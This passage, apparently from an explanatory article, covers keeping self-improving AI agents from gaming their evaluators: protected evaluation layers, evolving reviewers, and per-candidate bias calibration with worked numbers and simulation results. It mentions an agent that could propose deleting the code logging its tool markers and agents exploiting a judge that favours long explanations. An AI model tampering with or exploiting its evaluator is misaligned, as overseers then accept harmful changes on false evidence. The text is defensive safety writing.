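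In the Darwin Gödel Machine example, the code that logged the tool markers would belong to this layer. The agent could still propose deleting it, but the gate could not approve the deletion. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the layer, because evidence collected under the old rule does not show that a new rule is sound.

The bound on wrong acceptances depends on the protection working. A company has to provide that protection by other means, such as running the evaluator under an account that the agent cannot access. The layer also cannot correct a badly chosen goal or test data that the agent has already seen. An agent can exploit a protected judge without tampering with it, for instance by learning that it gives long explanations higher scores.

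Protecting an evaluator by keeping it fixed also means it can become outdated as the agent improves. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues for letting the evaluator improve too. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, adding a reviewer that evolved alongside the coding agent improved results over the fixed evaluator alone. This comparison does not separate the benefit of an evolving reviewer from the benefit of having a reviewer at all. In a second experiment, on mathematical proofs, an evolving grader that wrote its own marking scheme outperformed fixed graders while using a third of the search resources.

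Even these systems keep something outside the agent's control. The proof grader was anchored to human grades from the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), the Red Queen system also freezes each evaluator for a period and replaces it only after testing the new one against known correct answers. Another system lets agents change their benchmark but keeps Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as a fixed verifier. The equivalent for the ticket agent would be a set of patches that engineers have graded and the agent has never seen.

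*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* adds that a company should record which permissions, data and components each evaluation depends on. Changing any of them would trigger a new check, even if the evaluator's code had stayed the same.

### Calibrating the evaluator for each candidate

A judge that agreed with engineers about last month's patches may overrate this month's if a rewrite has changed the agent's style. Lonkar therefore measures the evaluator's bias afresh for every candidate. The gate freezes the candidate and runs it and the comparison version on two new samples of tasks. The everyday evaluator scores the first sample. Both that evaluator and a more trusted reference procedure, such as a deterministic test or a panel of engineers, score the second. The lower bound on the true gain is

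(measured gain − margin) − (estimated bias + margin)

where the bias is the amount by which the everyday evaluator overstates the gain.

Suppose a judge model's scores show that a rewrite improved the ticket agent by 15 points, but the second sample shows that they overstate the gain by 12 points, so the best estimate of the true gain is 3 points. With 20,000 tasks in the first sample and 80,000 in the second, each margin is about 2.3 points for the first test in a series with three measures. The lower bound on the true gain is therefore (15 − 2.3) − (12 + 2.3), or −1.6 points, and the gate rejects the rewrite. The second sample has to be four times as large to give the same margin because the disagreement between two evaluators can span twice as wide a range as the gain itself.

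Lonkar tested this in simulations with ten candidates each, about half of them harmful. The harmful ones lowered the true score by 10 points, but the evaluator overstated every candidate's gain by 25. Without calibration, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulations. About three simulations would be expected to contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the uncalibrated gate was almost useless. With calibration, the gate accepted no harmful candidates. It accepted every beneficial one when each sample had 20,000 observations, but only 66% with 5,000.

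The method fails if the second sample is unrepresentative. In another simulation, the evaluator's bias was 25 points on the tasks used for the decision but only 5 points on the calibration tasks, and the calibrated gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 runs. This could happen to the ticket agent if engineers graded only short, simple patches and the judge overrated long ones.

The time needed for calibration is a further problem. Lonkar's formula requires about 68,000 calibration tasks per measure to detect a gain ten points above the threshold, even for the first candidate. If engineers needed two minutes to compare each pair of patches, this worst case would take more than 2,200 hours. If the judge's estimate of the difference was off by a full point in 10% of pairs and correct in the rest, a standard approximation suggests about 1,100 pairs, or some 37 hours of work, for each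 measure.

Calibration is also only as good as the reference procedure. If engineers and the judge both overlook the same security flaw, their scores will agree and the estimated bias will be zero. An average score can also hide a rare disaster, so Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for such events.

The Seaquest program worked well when the agent finished it and failed only after the divers changed their behaviour, so neither a protected gate nor a calibrated one would have caught the failure. Detecting such a failure requires a check that runs during deployment. Before relying on one, the company could copy the ticket agent into a test environment, break things it depends on, and count how many of the resulting failures raise an alarm. The agent could write the checks, but someone else should choose what to break.
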